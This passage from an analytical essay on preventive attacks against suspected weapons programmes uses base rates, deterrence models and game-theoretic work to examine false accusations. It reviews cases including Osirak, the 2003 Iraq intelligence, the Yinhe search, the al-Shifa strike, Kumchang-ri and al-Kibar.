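The objection is stronger for preventive attacks. The country that acts receives most of the protection, while the people of the accused country suffer most of the harm if the accusation is false. Suppose foreigners bear 80 of the 100 units of harm (F) from the more harmful mistake. A government that counts only its own country's losses will set F at 20 and act on a 4% chance that the threat is real, rather than waiting for the 17% chance it would require if it counted everyone's losses.

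## How a lower bar affects false accusations and reasons to comply

The action threshold shows how likely a threat must be before a response is worthwhile, but not how likely the threat is. That depends partly on the evidence and partly on the base rate, which is the share of comparable cases in which the suspected violation is real, before anyone considers the new evidence. Bayes' rule combines the two. Let b be the base rate, t the share of violators that a warning system flags, and f the share of innocent states that it flags. The probability that a flagged state is guilty is then:

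bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

When violations are rare, most of the states flagged by a system that seems reliable can be innocent. If 1% of cases are violations, and a system flags 90% of violators and 5% of innocent states, then out of 10,000 cases it flags 90 of the 100 violators and 495 of the 9,900 innocent states. Only 90 of the 585 flagged states, or about 15%, are guilty.

Leaders who fear missing a violator might respond to weaker signs. Suppose they then flag 99% of violators and 30% of innocent states.

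| Trigger | Violators flagged, of 100 | Innocent states flagged, of 9,900 | Chance that a flagged state is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 90 | 495 | about 15% |
| Looser | 99 | 2,970 | about 3% |

The looser trigger catches nine more violators and produces 2,475 more false accusations, or 275 for each extra violator. The 3% average overstates the chance that an additional flagged state is guilty, because it includes the cases that the stricter trigger would have flagged anyway. Of the 2,484 states that only the looser trigger flags, 9 are guilty, or about 0.4%. A government considering a lower bar should compare this 0.4% with its action threshold. If the threshold is 4%, as in the earlier starting case, responding to the stricter trigger is worthwhile, but responding to the additional states is not.

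The base rate matters as much as the quality of the evidence. If 20% of the cases were real, a state flagged by the stricter trigger would be about 82% likely to be guilty, and one flagged by the looser trigger about 45%. So it is reasonable to be quicker to suspect a state that has cheated before. But the base rate is hard to estimate because it depends on which cases count as comparable. Most countries with research reactors have never tried to build a bomb, while several hostile dictatorships have, and a hostile dictatorship with a research reactor belongs to both groups. There are also few past cases. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when governments targeted nuclear sites in countries without nuclear weapons. According to his introduction, many of the programmes were officially peaceful and under international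 safeguards. That doesn't prove they were innocent, but it makes it harder to tell how often the suspicions were right.

### Why catching more violators can deter less

Innocent states are not the only reason to worry about a low bar. It can also make cheating more attractive. Suppose that punishment costs a state 100 and that cheating, if it goes unpunished, gains the state G. A state that complies still has an expected loss of 100f, because the accuser sometimes punishes innocent states. A state that cheats gains G but has an expected loss of 100t. Complying is the better choice only if:

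G < 100(t − f)

Deterrence therefore depends on the difference between a state's chance of punishment if it is guilty and its chance if it is innocent. Under the stricter trigger this difference is 0.90 − 0.05, or 0.85, so the threat deters any state that would gain less than 85 by cheating. Under the looser trigger it is 0.99 − 0.30, or 0.69, so the threat deters only states that would gain less than 69. The accuser could restore the earlier level of deterrence by raising the punishment from 100 to about 123, but an innocent state's expected loss would then be 37, up from 5 under the stricter trigger.

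The problem gets worse if the accuser repeats its assessment every year. If errors are independent from year to year, the probability of flagging an innocent state at least once in ten years is about 40% under the stricter trigger and about 97% under the looser one. Either trigger would almost certainly catch a state that cheated throughout the decade, so a state that plans ten years ahead has almost nothing to gain by complying under the looser one. Independence is a strong assumption, since the same ambiguous building may alarm analysts every year or never. But an innocent state that alarms them every year has even less reason to comply.

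A lower bar can also strengthen deterrence. A trigger that flagged 97% of violators and 11% of innocent states would raise the difference between these rates slightly, to 0.86, although only about 8% of the flagged states would be guilty. Lowering the bar strengthens deterrence as long as the additional evidence is more common among violators than among innocent states. This supports acting on evidence well short of proof, even if most of the accused are innocent. The looser trigger in the example weakens deterrence because it catches another 9% of violators but another 25% of innocent states. Much of what arouses suspicion in practice, such as secrecy about military sites or purchases of equipment with civilian uses, is common among innocent states too.

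Under a literal one percent doctrine, hardly any suspect could clear itself, even if innocent, so t and f would both be close to 1 and their difference close to 0.

### The same result in criminal law

Economists worked out this logic for criminal courts. *In dubio pro reo* (Nicita and Rizzolli, 2014) traces it to Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that heavier penalties could make up for offenders who escape conviction. Harris added wrongful convictions to the analysis in 1970, and in 1986 Png showed how they weaken deterrence. A wrongful acquittal raises the benefit of breaking the law, and a wrongful conviction lowers the benefit of obeying it. In Png's model, an extra percentage point of either error weakens deterrence equally.

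Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, argue that wrongful convictions do more damage to deterrence if people are averse to risk. A fine hurts an honest person more than a thief, because the thief has the stolen money to soften the loss. In two experiments, participants decided whether to steal from one another under different error rates, and wrongful punishment weakened deterrence more than failure to punish the guilty did. Petty theft in a laboratory is weak evidence about governments, but something similar could be true of states. A punished state that has cheated may have part of a weapon to bargain with, which a state that has complied would lack.

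Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, argues that wrongful convictions leave deterrence roughly unchanged when the mistake is about who committed a crime, rather than whether there was a crime at all. If a man considering a bank robbery decides against it, nobody will investigate that robbery, so he can't be wrongly convicted of it. A court may still convict him of somebody else's robbery, but that could happen whether or not he commits his own, so the risk makes both choices worse by about the same amount. In reply, Garoupa and Rizzolli, in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, argue that Lando's result holds only in special cases and that wrongful convictions generally weaken deterrence.

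States can make both kinds of mistake, about identity and about the act. If a smuggled bomb exploded and the victim blamed the wrong government, the mistake would be about identity, and Lando's argument would have some force. Falsely accusing a state of having a covert programme is a mistake about the act. The state faces this accusation only because it cannot prove that it is complying, so complying carries the risk of false accusation, as in Png's model.

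A lower bar also makes accusations less convincing to others. Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, points out that when wrongful convictions are frequent, a smaller share of the people with a criminal record are guilty, so the record means less and its stigma deters less. Accusations between states also depend on third parties, who decide whether to join in sanctions. In the detection example, an accusation is right about one time in seven under the stricter trigger and about one time in thirty under the looser one. Allies who know this have good reason to stop cooperating, which would make it harder for the accuser to punish a state that really is cheating.

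### The assurance dilemma

A state may also expect its rival to punish it deliberately, even if it complies and the rival knows that it does. To prevent this fear, the rival has to offer an assurance, a credible promise not to punish a state that complies. In *The Art of Coercion*, the political scientist Pauly (2025) argues that coercion often fails because this assurance is missing. By his count, strong states get their way through coercion only about a third of the time. He thinks that targets often believe the threat but resist because they expect to be punished anyway, whereas the usual explanation is that the threats were not credible or not severe enough.

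Pauly calls the underlying problem the assurance dilemma. Steps that make a threat more credible tend to make the matching assurance less credible. A president who moves bombers within range and describes the target's government as evil shows he is willing to attack, but he also makes it harder for that government to believe he will send the bombers home if it gives in. In the book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly adds that a target cannot truly avoid the punishment if the coercer is insincere, for instance because the coercer wants to bring down the government whatever it does about its weapons.

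Suppose a state trusts the stricter trigger but thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival will punish it regardless. The trigger then matters only in the remaining 60% of cases, so in the deterrence formula the difference that deters cheating falls from 0.85 to 0.51. This drop is larger than the one caused by switching to the looser trigger. Better intelligence cannot reverse it, because the state doubts the rival's intentions, not its accuracy.

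Pauly studies pressure on South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran over their nuclear programmes. He also used the Iranian negotiations as the case study for an article on the dilemma, according to the Watson Institute's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024). Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for sanctions relief. In 2018 the United States left the agreement and reimposed its sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Whatever the merits of that decision, it gave any government considering a similar bargain reason to think there was a real chance it would be punished even if it complied.

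Power makes the dilemma worse. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that the credibility of a coercer's assurances depends on its power and its reputation for restraint. A very powerful state can easily carry out its threats, but little stops it from doing so even after the target has given in. A reputation for restraint helps, but a state with a low evidential bar will find it hard to keep one, because outsiders cannot easily tell an honest mistake from a pretext.

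Threats are still necessary, since an assurance gives a state no reason to comply if it could cheat without being punished. A defender of a low bar might also argue that it gives innocent states a strong motive to invite inspectors, because they know a rival will act on slight suspicion. There is some theoretical support for encouraging inspections. Benson and Wen (2012) compared a model in which states can arm in secret with one in which inspectors can verify what they do. Ambiguity was best for everyone only under limited conditions, when doubt alone was enough to deter an enemy. In most circumstances, inspections were more likely to lead to peace without new nuclear weapons. But a state has little reason to accept inspections unless a clean report will lower its rival's suspicion enough to keep the rival from acting.

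### Attacks on states that have no programme

The detection example treats the base rate as fixed. But a state decides whether to start a secret programme partly by guessing how its rival will respond, and the rival decides whether to attack partly by guessing what the state has done. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro modelled this interaction in *Known Unknowns* (2014). In their model, one state can invest in a weapon that would shift the balance of power, and its rival can fight a preventive war before the weapon is ready. The two bargain over something they both want, and the weapon would let the first state demand a larger share. The rival knows what is at stake and how much damage a war would do, but has only imperfect information about whether the first state has invested.

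If the rival would lose less from the weapon than from a war, it does not attack. If it would lose more from the weapon and the investment is easy to see, there is still no war, because the potential proliferator expects an attack before the weapon is ready and so doesn't invest. Preventive war becomes possible when the shift in power would be large and the investment might escape notice.

In that situation neither side can settle on a predictable policy. If the rival never attacked without evidence, the potential proliferator would invest in secret. If the state always invested, the rival would always attack, which would make investing a waste of money. The state would then stop, and the rival would no longer have a reason to attack. In the only stable outcome, the state sometimes invests and the rival sometimes attacks without evidence, so some attacks hit states with no programme. This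 can happen even if everyone is rational and reads the intelligence correctly, because the rival knows that it may be attacking an innocent state and still considers the gamble reasonable.

A simplified version with hypothetical numbers shows how often the rival would be wrong. Suppose that a war does the rival 20 units of harm, the other state's weapon would do it 100, and an attack always destroys the programme. A rival that has seen no evidence is indifferent between attacking and waiting when the chance of a hidden programme is 20%, its action threshold. In the stable outcome the chance must be exactly 20%, since the rival would otherwise always attack or never attack. So four out of five attacks without evidence hit a state with no programme. If better aircraft reduce the harm from war to 5 units, the threshold falls to 5%, and 19 out of 20 such attacks hit a state with no programme.

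This matches a more surprising result in *Known Unknowns*, that more effective preventive wars are more likely to be fought against states that are not arming. A defender of early action can fairly reply that fewer states arm in that case because the threat deters them. Unlike in the simple formula with a fixed punishment, attacks without evidence do deter in this model, because they destroy the weapon and so remove the benefit of cheating. But most of the wars that maintain this deterrence are against innocent states. Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the 2003 American invasion of Iraq.

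### When the doubt is about progress

Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe think the doubt is usually about how far a nuclear programme has got, rather than whether it exists. In *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), they commented on an early version of Debs and Monteiro's model. They observed that the United States knew about the Soviet nuclear programme, and Egypt about Israel's, long before either programme succeeded, but neither government knew how far the work had got. Bas and Coe argue that President Truman held back from a preventive war partly because his government expected the Soviet bomb to take much longer than it did. They also point out that the early version of the model gave the proliferator only one attempt, so secrecy lost its value as soon as the other side learned of the programme.

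Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, built a model around this doubt. A programme has an early stage and a late stage, and each period of investment has some chance of moving it forward. The rival occasionally gets a reliable report of the stage. Unless the two make a deal, the proliferator invests at every opportunity. The rival tolerates the early work and attacks when it learns that the programme has reached the late stage, or when it has gone so long without a report that the late stage seems likely enough. A mistaken preventive war in this model is therefore fought against a state whose programme is less advanced than the attacker believed, whereas in *Known Unknowns* the victim may have no programme at all.

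Their formula shows how suspicion can grow without new evidence. Suppose that in each period an early programme has a 20% chance of reaching the late stage, and a late one has a 10% chance of producing a bomb. One period after a report that the programme is still early, the rival's estimate that it has reached the late stage is 18%. Without another report, the estimate rises to 59% after five periods and 80% after ten. If the two chances are swapped, so that late programmes finish faster, the estimate never rises above about 44%, because a late programme would probably have produced a bomb already and the model assumes that everyone would know about it.

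Waiting for a clear report is dangerous too. Suppose a late-stage programme has a 10% chance of producing a bomb in each period, and the rival has a 30% chance of getting a report in any period when no bomb is produced. The bomb then arrives before the report about 27% of the time. If the chance of a report is only 10%, the bomb arrives first about 53% of the time. A government with poor intelligence therefore has a stronger case for attacking early than one with good intelligence, but it is also more likely to be wrong about what it is attacking.

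The two models disagree most sharply about the value of better monitoring. In *Known Unknowns*, it leads to peace because a state that expects its rival to see the investment does not invest. Bas and Coe find that better monitoring, like policies that delay a programme, may instead encourage proliferation. The Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* explains that a government with good intelligence can see when a programme has made little progress and may become complacent, giving the proliferator a chance to finish. The models seem to disagree because they treat the start of a programme differently. In Bas and Coe's model, the rival does not punish early work, so being able to see that work clearly does not deter the proliferator. The peaceful result in *Known Unknowns* looks more plausible if the rival would respond to early work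 or reward a state for not beginning it.

Bas and Coe's historical evidence supports their emphasis on progress. They examined 219 cases. According to the Chicago Policy Review, preventive attacks occurred in about 6% of the cases in which intelligence estimates put a bomb less than four years away, compared with 1.9% of those in which it was further off. Governments were also more than fourteen times as likely to consider an attack seriously when the estimate was short. The percentages rest on only a handful of attacks. About 94% of the short estimates did not lead to an attack, so governments have not usually treated a nearby bomb as sufficient reason for war. It is hard to tell from these figures whether they held back because they doubted the evidence or because the consequences of war would have been too severe.

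In later work on deals, Bas and Coe find that a state is most likely to agree to stop either early, when its programme is rudimentary, or late, when others believe it is close to success. The late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse the early deal and continue its programme. This complicates the case for assurance, because a promise of good treatment can encourage cheating if it offers the most to states that are nearly finished.

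Uncertainty about future power can also make war less likely. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, Bas and Schub drop the common assumption that states know how power will shift. In their model, states estimate the shift from past and present capabilities. Fear that a rival will grow stronger still causes some wars, but fewer than in models with perfect foresight.

### Iraq after the Osirak strike

War ends the game in both *Known Unknowns* and Bas and Coe's model, but a state hit by a real air strike usually survives and has a new reason to hide its activities. In the best-known example, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad on 7 June 1981. Iraq had bought the reactor from France in 1976 and said it was for research. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Israel was convinced that the reactor supported a secret weapons programme, and wanted to strike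 before it began operating because bombing it later could have caused a meltdown.

Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a covert nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before. The programme was grossly inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was nearly able to build a weapon. If she is right, Israel's accusation was at best premature in 1981 and became true partly because Israel had acted on it. Iraq turned from the reactor to enriching uranium at undeclared sites, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found a much larger effort than outsiders had suspected.

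Her account also contains the best argument for the other side, which is that the strike delayed Iraq's programme. Losing the reactor forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Israel claimed to have set the programme back by at least a decade, and Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, writes that many Western observers and officials came to see the raid as a success. The Modern War Institute also judges it a success by Israel's own justification, because it eliminated the reactor and any weapons work that depended on it. Supporters can add that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. With one, Saddam Hussein might have kept Kuwait, but instead the war and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

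In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts that the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb by much. He argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, that outsiders would probably have detected an attempt to use it that way, and that the attack may have increased Saddam's commitment to getting a bomb. The blog Duck of Minerva contrasts his work with a claim that the raid had halted Saddam's nuclear ambitions "forever". That claim, at least, is clearly wrong, because Iraq kept pursuing a bomb over the next ten years.

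The argument about delay depends on what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor, and nobody can know that. Saddam might have expelled the inspectors and made plutonium, or started a secret enrichment programme anyway during his war with Iran. The evidence that Iraq pursued nuclear weapons in secret after 1981 is much firmer, because it concerns what Iraqi officials and scientists did.

Bas and Coe's model is consistent with both readings. In the case above, a late programme has a 10% chance of producing a bomb in each period and the rival has a 30% chance of a report, so the bomb comes first about 27% of the time. Suppose that a strike drives the programme underground, cutting the chance of a report to 10% and the chance of a bomb to 5%. The bomb then comes first about 34% of the time, so the strike has made a surprise more likely, though probably later. If the strike instead cuts the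 chance of a bomb to 3%, the bomb comes first about 24% of the time, and the attacker is better off in both the likelihood and the timing of a surprise.

How much a strike slows a programme depends on how much the target already knows. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that limited preventive attacks may halt a programme temporarily but can increase the danger when the target already has advanced nuclear capabilities. It also warns that driving a programme underground can give the attacker a false sense of security. In December 2024, Messmer's *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme* used Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor as a warning against attacking Iran, which had far more nuclear expertise than Iraq did in 1981. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the following June.

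## Iraq and four other decisions made on weak evidence

Most of the five later decisions below are easier to judge than the Osirak strike, because someone eventually inspected the ship, tunnel or reactor remains in question.

| Case | Suspicion | Response | What turned out to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | Chemical and biological weapons, and a revived nuclear programme | Invasion | No stockpiles and no active nuclear programme |
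| The Yinhe, 1993 | Ingredients for poison gas on a Chinese ship, bound for Iran | Weeks of shadowing, then a search | No such chemicals on board |
| Al-Shifa, 1998 | A nerve gas ingredient at a factory in Sudan | Cruise missile strike | No public proof that the factory made it |
| Kumchang-ri, 1998–2000 | A secret reactor or plutonium plant under a North Korean mountain | Negotiated inspections | Empty tunnels |
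| Al-Kibar, 2007 | A secret Syrian reactor for making nuclear weapons | The United States held back and Israel bombed it | A nearly finished, undeclared reactor |

One suspicion in five in this table was clearly right, but the table can't be used to estimate how often such suspicions are right. These cases are famous partly because they ended in embarrassment or an explosion. Warnings that officials checked and quietly dropped are mostly forgotten, and secret programmes that nobody suspected are missing altogether. The cases can still show that a certain kind of mistake happens, and roughly how serious its consequences are. They also let readers compare what leaders believed with what they did, which matters because only a leader who knowingly acts on a small chance is following the one percent doctrine.

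### What the agencies believed about Iraq

In September 2002, during the debate over war with Iraq, members of the Senate intelligence committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the joint view of the American intelligence agencies. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's later report, the agencies had never produced one devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, and their last thorough joint assessment was from December 2000. They finished this one in about three weeks.

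In the *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the agencies wrote that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons". They thought it had probably stocked 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents, much of it made in the past year, and had mobile plants to make biological ones. They did not think it had a nuclear weapon yet, but most believed it had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb between 2007 and 2009, or within a year if it got enriched uranium or plutonium from abroad.

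The agencies also graded their confidence in these judgments. They had high confidence that Iraq possessed banned chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and moderate confidence that it had no nuclear weapon but would probably get one by the end of the decade. They had low confidence about what Saddam Hussein would do with his weapons, including whether he would attack the United States or, in desperation, share them with al-Qaeda.

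The high confidence is odd, because the agencies admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes and had little on the size of the chemical stockpile. They relied heavily on the fact that Iraq had once had such weapons, had lied about them and had never fully accounted for them. For instance, they inferred from gaps in Iraq's accounts to UN inspectors that it still had up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles. They also assumed that Iraq was good at hiding things, as it had been before 1991, and concluded that they were seeing only part of its efforts.

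Several offices dissented on particular points. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) agreed that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons but saw no compelling case that he had a full programme to get them. The main disagreement was over high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to that, though the department still believed the nuclear programme had restarted. INR thought they were most likely for artillery rockets, because Iraq wanted so many and made so little effort to hide the purchases. In an annex on page 84, INR also called the claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was developing its small drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents.

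Later evidence supported these dissents, but none of the dissenters disputed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A president who agreed with all of them would still have believed at the start of 2003 that Iraq had these weapons.

The public knew less about the doubts. The government published an unclassified version of the estimate that October, but it left out the agencies' admission that they had little specific information on Iraq's chemical stockpile. An appendix on the Australian Parliament's website marks the words that were in the classified text but not in the public one.

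### The inspectors and the inquiries

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away. They made hundreds of visits and found no stockpiles. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He also said Iraq was unlikely to have been able to use the tubes in centrifuges, and that documents describing a sale of uranium by Niger were not authentic. Hans Blix, whose inspectors covered the other weapons, said he needed several more months. His team had found one real violation, a missile that flew further than the UN's limit of 150 kilometres, and Iraq had begun to destroy those missiles under supervision. The invasion began less than two weeks after the two men reported to the Council.

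How much these visits should have lowered suspicion depends on how likely inspectors were to miss a real arsenal. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst was 90% sure Iraq had one. If inspectors would miss it three times in ten, finding nothing should have cut the estimate to about 73%. If they would miss it only one time in ten, the estimate should have fallen to 47%. But an analyst who thought Iraq hid things so well that inspectors would miss an arsenal nine times in ten would still have been 89% sure. The assumption of skilful deception was reasonable after the discoveries of 1991, but it meant that inspections, the best available check, could barely change the estimate.

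After the invasion, the United States sent its own search team, the Iraq Survey Group. Its final report, issued in 2004 under Charles Duelfer, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam wanted to be able to resume the work once sanctions were gone. Defenders of the war have relied on that second finding ever since, but it concerns what Saddam hoped to do, whereas the agencies had told the president that the weapons existed.

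A presidential commission led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman reported in 2005. According to the Arms Control Association, it found that American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their prewar judgements about Iraq's suspected weapons, and that their intelligence on North Korea and Iran was not much better. The commission's chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, notes that the title of the prewar intelligence estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, stated its conclusion. The commissioners found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, but they had no authority to investigate how politicians used those judgements.

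### A remote chance or a mistaken certainty

Bush and Blair seem to have acted on a near-certain but mistaken belief that Iraq had banned weapons. A government that insisted on being 90% sure could have made the same error, because its agencies were telling it that they were confident. On the question of weapons, then, the war was not an example of the one percent doctrine, though it is often treated as one. A higher standard of evidence would have helped only if somebody had also tested the evidence harder.

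The other part of the argument looks more like Cheney's rule. Iraq's supposed weapons became intolerable after September 11 because of the fear that terrorists would get them, and on this question the agencies were not confident at all. They judged that Baghdad was for now avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States, because exposure would give Washington a stronger reason for war. They thought Saddam would turn to al-Qaeda, if at all, as a last chance for revenge. Suppose leaders were 95% sure that Iraq had the weapons and thought that, if it did, there was a 2% chance of a transfer to terrorists. The probability of the danger they feared was then about 1.9%. Their near-certainty about the weapons made the whole case feel much stronger than that.

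It's hard to say how much this fear mattered in private. Bush and Blair also gave other reasons for the war, such as Iraq's defiance of UN resolutions and the brutality of its government. The doctrine probably explains why a possible transfer of weapons seemed worth a war, but not why so many people thought Iraq had them.

### What the Iraq war cost

The Costs of War project at Brown University estimated in 2023 that violence had directly killed about 280,000 to 315,000 people in Iraq since the invasion, most of them civilians. Nearly 4,500 American soldiers died. A survey of Iraqi households published in 2013 was meant to include deaths from disease and ruined services as well. It estimated roughly 460,000 more deaths by mid-2011 than Iraq would otherwise have had, with a very wide margin of error.

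The Brown project put the cost to the American government of its wars in Iraq and Syria at about $1.8 trillion by 2023, and at $2.9 trillion by 2050 including future care for veterans. The first figure is close to the high estimate Nordhaus published before the invasion. Both the death toll and the cost include the later war against Islamic State, which grew out of the al-Qaeda branch that formed in Iraq after 2003. The invasion was not the only cause of all this, and Saddam would have gone on killing Iraqis had he stayed in power. But even a small fraction of the total would make F, the cost of a mistaken response, enormous.

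### The search of the Yinhe

A decade earlier, American officials had been just as sure that the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship, was taking two ingredients of poison gas, thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, to Iran. They received the intelligence in July 1993, and it went straight to the president. John Tkacik, then INR's lead China analyst, recalled in *Spy vs. Spy* (Van Heijst, 2018) that his colleagues thought it was "solid gold intelligence". Customs officers in Singapore then found the suspect container listed on the ship's manifest. The story was also plausible because American officials had a lot of evidence that China was selling weapons to Iran.

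The Americans first asked China's foreign ministry privately whether exporting the chemical would be illegal. After hearing that it would, they told the ministry what they believed was on the ship. China denied it and in early August made the dispute public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*, American warships and aircraft followed the Yinhe around the Persian Gulf while diplomats looked for a country that would let it dock. Saudi officials eventually led a search of its 600 containers at the port of Dammam, with American and Chinese delegations present. The suspect container held, in Tkacik's words, "toys, ballpoint pens, and a lot of anodyne stuff", and the chemical was not in any of the others either.

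The State Department called the inconvenience "unfortunate" but did not apologise. China demanded a public apology and $13 million, the Los Angeles Times reported in *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. The United States had recently imposed trade sanctions on China for allegedly sending missile parts to Pakistan, and Chinese officials now argued that if US intelligence was wrong about the ship, it could also be wrong about the missiles. Tkacik said in 2001 that the Chinese had cited the Yinhe ever since as a reason not to listen. He still considered China's conduct in those years highly problematic, so the false accusation may have made it easier to dismiss true ones.

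Some officials were unrepentant. One told the Los Angeles Times that he didn't care whether the chemicals had been on the ship, because what mattered was that people would see the United States act. This defence is weak, because if Washington stops ships whether or not they carry chemicals, shippers have less reason to leave the chemicals behind. Other officials insisted that the crew had unloaded or dumped the cargo on the way, which nobody could disprove.

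Tkacik was never sure whether the intelligence had been bad luck or a Chinese trap. The possibility of a trap deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a rival that knows its accuser will act on slight evidence can plant some, wait for the accusation, and then prove its innocence in public. Nobody has shown that China did this, but a lower standard of evidence would make such a trap easier to set.

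### The strike on al-Shifa

On 7 August 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. Thirteen days later, the United States fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan and at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan.

The published evidence against the factory was a soil sample. Rouhi (1999) reports in *Analytical credibility* that American officials said it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve gas VX. The sample was supposedly collected near the plant two months before the attack and analysed in a laboratory a month later. The government released few other details, so outside chemists could not check the result.

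Human Rights Watch (1998) pointed out that even a correct result would show only that the chemical had been present months before the attack, while a lawful target must be serving a military purpose when it is attacked. The organisation called for an inspection of the factory and other sites in Sudan, release of the evidence, and compensation for the injured and the family of the one person killed. A chemist hired by the factory owner's lawyers later tested samples from the ruins and found no EMPTA.

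Defenders of the missile strike on al-Shifa have a better case than people often allow, though it is indirect. Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda member, testified in an American court in 2001 about the group's chemical weapons work in Khartoum. An essay in The New York Review of Books called his testimony partial but striking corroboration of the Clinton administration's claims. The testimony makes it more likely that somebody in the city was working on such weapons, but it doesn't establish that the work was happening at al-Shifa, which is what the strike required.

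Of the five decisions, this one, made three years before Cheney's remark, comes closest to the doctrine's reasoning. Sandy Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, told the 9/11 Commission that he had thought about what would happen if the government spared the factory and somebody released nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later. That fear of missing a violation can justify hitting almost any target where a violation is possible. But Berger and his colleagues also said they had trusted the intelligence, so they did not believe they were acting on a one percent chance.

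If the strike was a mistake, its harm may have gone well beyond the one death, because the factory had made a large share of Sudan's medicines. Werner Daum, the German ambassador there at the time, later guessed that tens of thousands of people died for lack of them. He had no count to support the figure, and it may be far too high. Nobody seems to have measured the real number, which makes F hard to estimate, since a wrong strike can cause deaths that nobody connects with it. The strike also wrecked the site where inspectors could have settled whether it was a mistake.

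### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In the same month as the al-Shifa strike, American newspapers reported that North Korea was digging a huge underground complex at Kumchang-ri. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea had frozen its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two safer reactors. Building a new reactor of the old type would have broken the deal.

Several things made the site suspicious. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, satellites had detected tunnels and pipelines there since 1989, and the military crew that built North Korea's main nuclear complex at Yongbyon was working on the site. The amount of soil being removed suggested a space large enough for a reactor, and nearby dams could have supplied cooling water. FAS's *Kumchangni* reports that in October 1998 a South Korean opposition lawmaker went further, claiming that the plant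 would start up within about six years and soon yield enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

North Korea said the tunnels were for storing food and asked for $300 million to allow an inspection. After months of talks, it dropped the demand and agreed to inspections. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States promised a pilot project to help grow potatoes and continued to send food aid that it described as strictly humanitarian. NTI reports that North Korea received 600,000 tons of food after the inspection, worth about as much as the $300 million it had first requested.

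A team of fourteen Americans spent three days at the site in May 1999. According to the State Department statement in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), they measured and filmed the tunnels and crossed them repeatedly by a route they chose themselves. They found mostly bare rock, no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment, and no attempt to hide any part of the complex. American experts concluded that the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon and poorly designed for separating plutonium. A second team found the tunnels unchanged and still empty a year later, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

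The inspections left some doubt. North Korea could still have adapted the tunnels with a lot of work, and nobody outside the country established what they were for. NTI cites a defector who said the tunnels ventilated fumes from an underground uranium mill about 30 kilometres away. Critics could also say that Washington had taught North Korea to demand compensation for access.

Finding the tunnels at one site empty did not rule out secret nuclear work elsewhere in North Korea. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, the Agreed Framework collapsed, and in October 2006 North Korea tested a bomb made with plutonium from Yongbyon. Anyone who took the empty tunnels as proof of good faith was wrong. But bombing them in 1998 would not have prevented the 2006 test, since the plutonium was elsewhere, and the attack could have started a war on the Korean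 peninsula.

### The reactor at al-Kibar

Syria is the case where the suspicion was right. American agencies had noticed contacts between North Korean nuclear officials and senior Syrians by 2001, and in 2005 they found a large building near the Euphrates whose purpose they could not tell from the outside. In April 2007 Israeli officials brought Washington dozens of photographs of its interior and exterior. In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), intelligence officials described how they had matched the windows, doors and ducts in the photographs with satellite images of the building. It contained a reactor like North Korea's at Yongbyon and had no power lines to carry electricity away.

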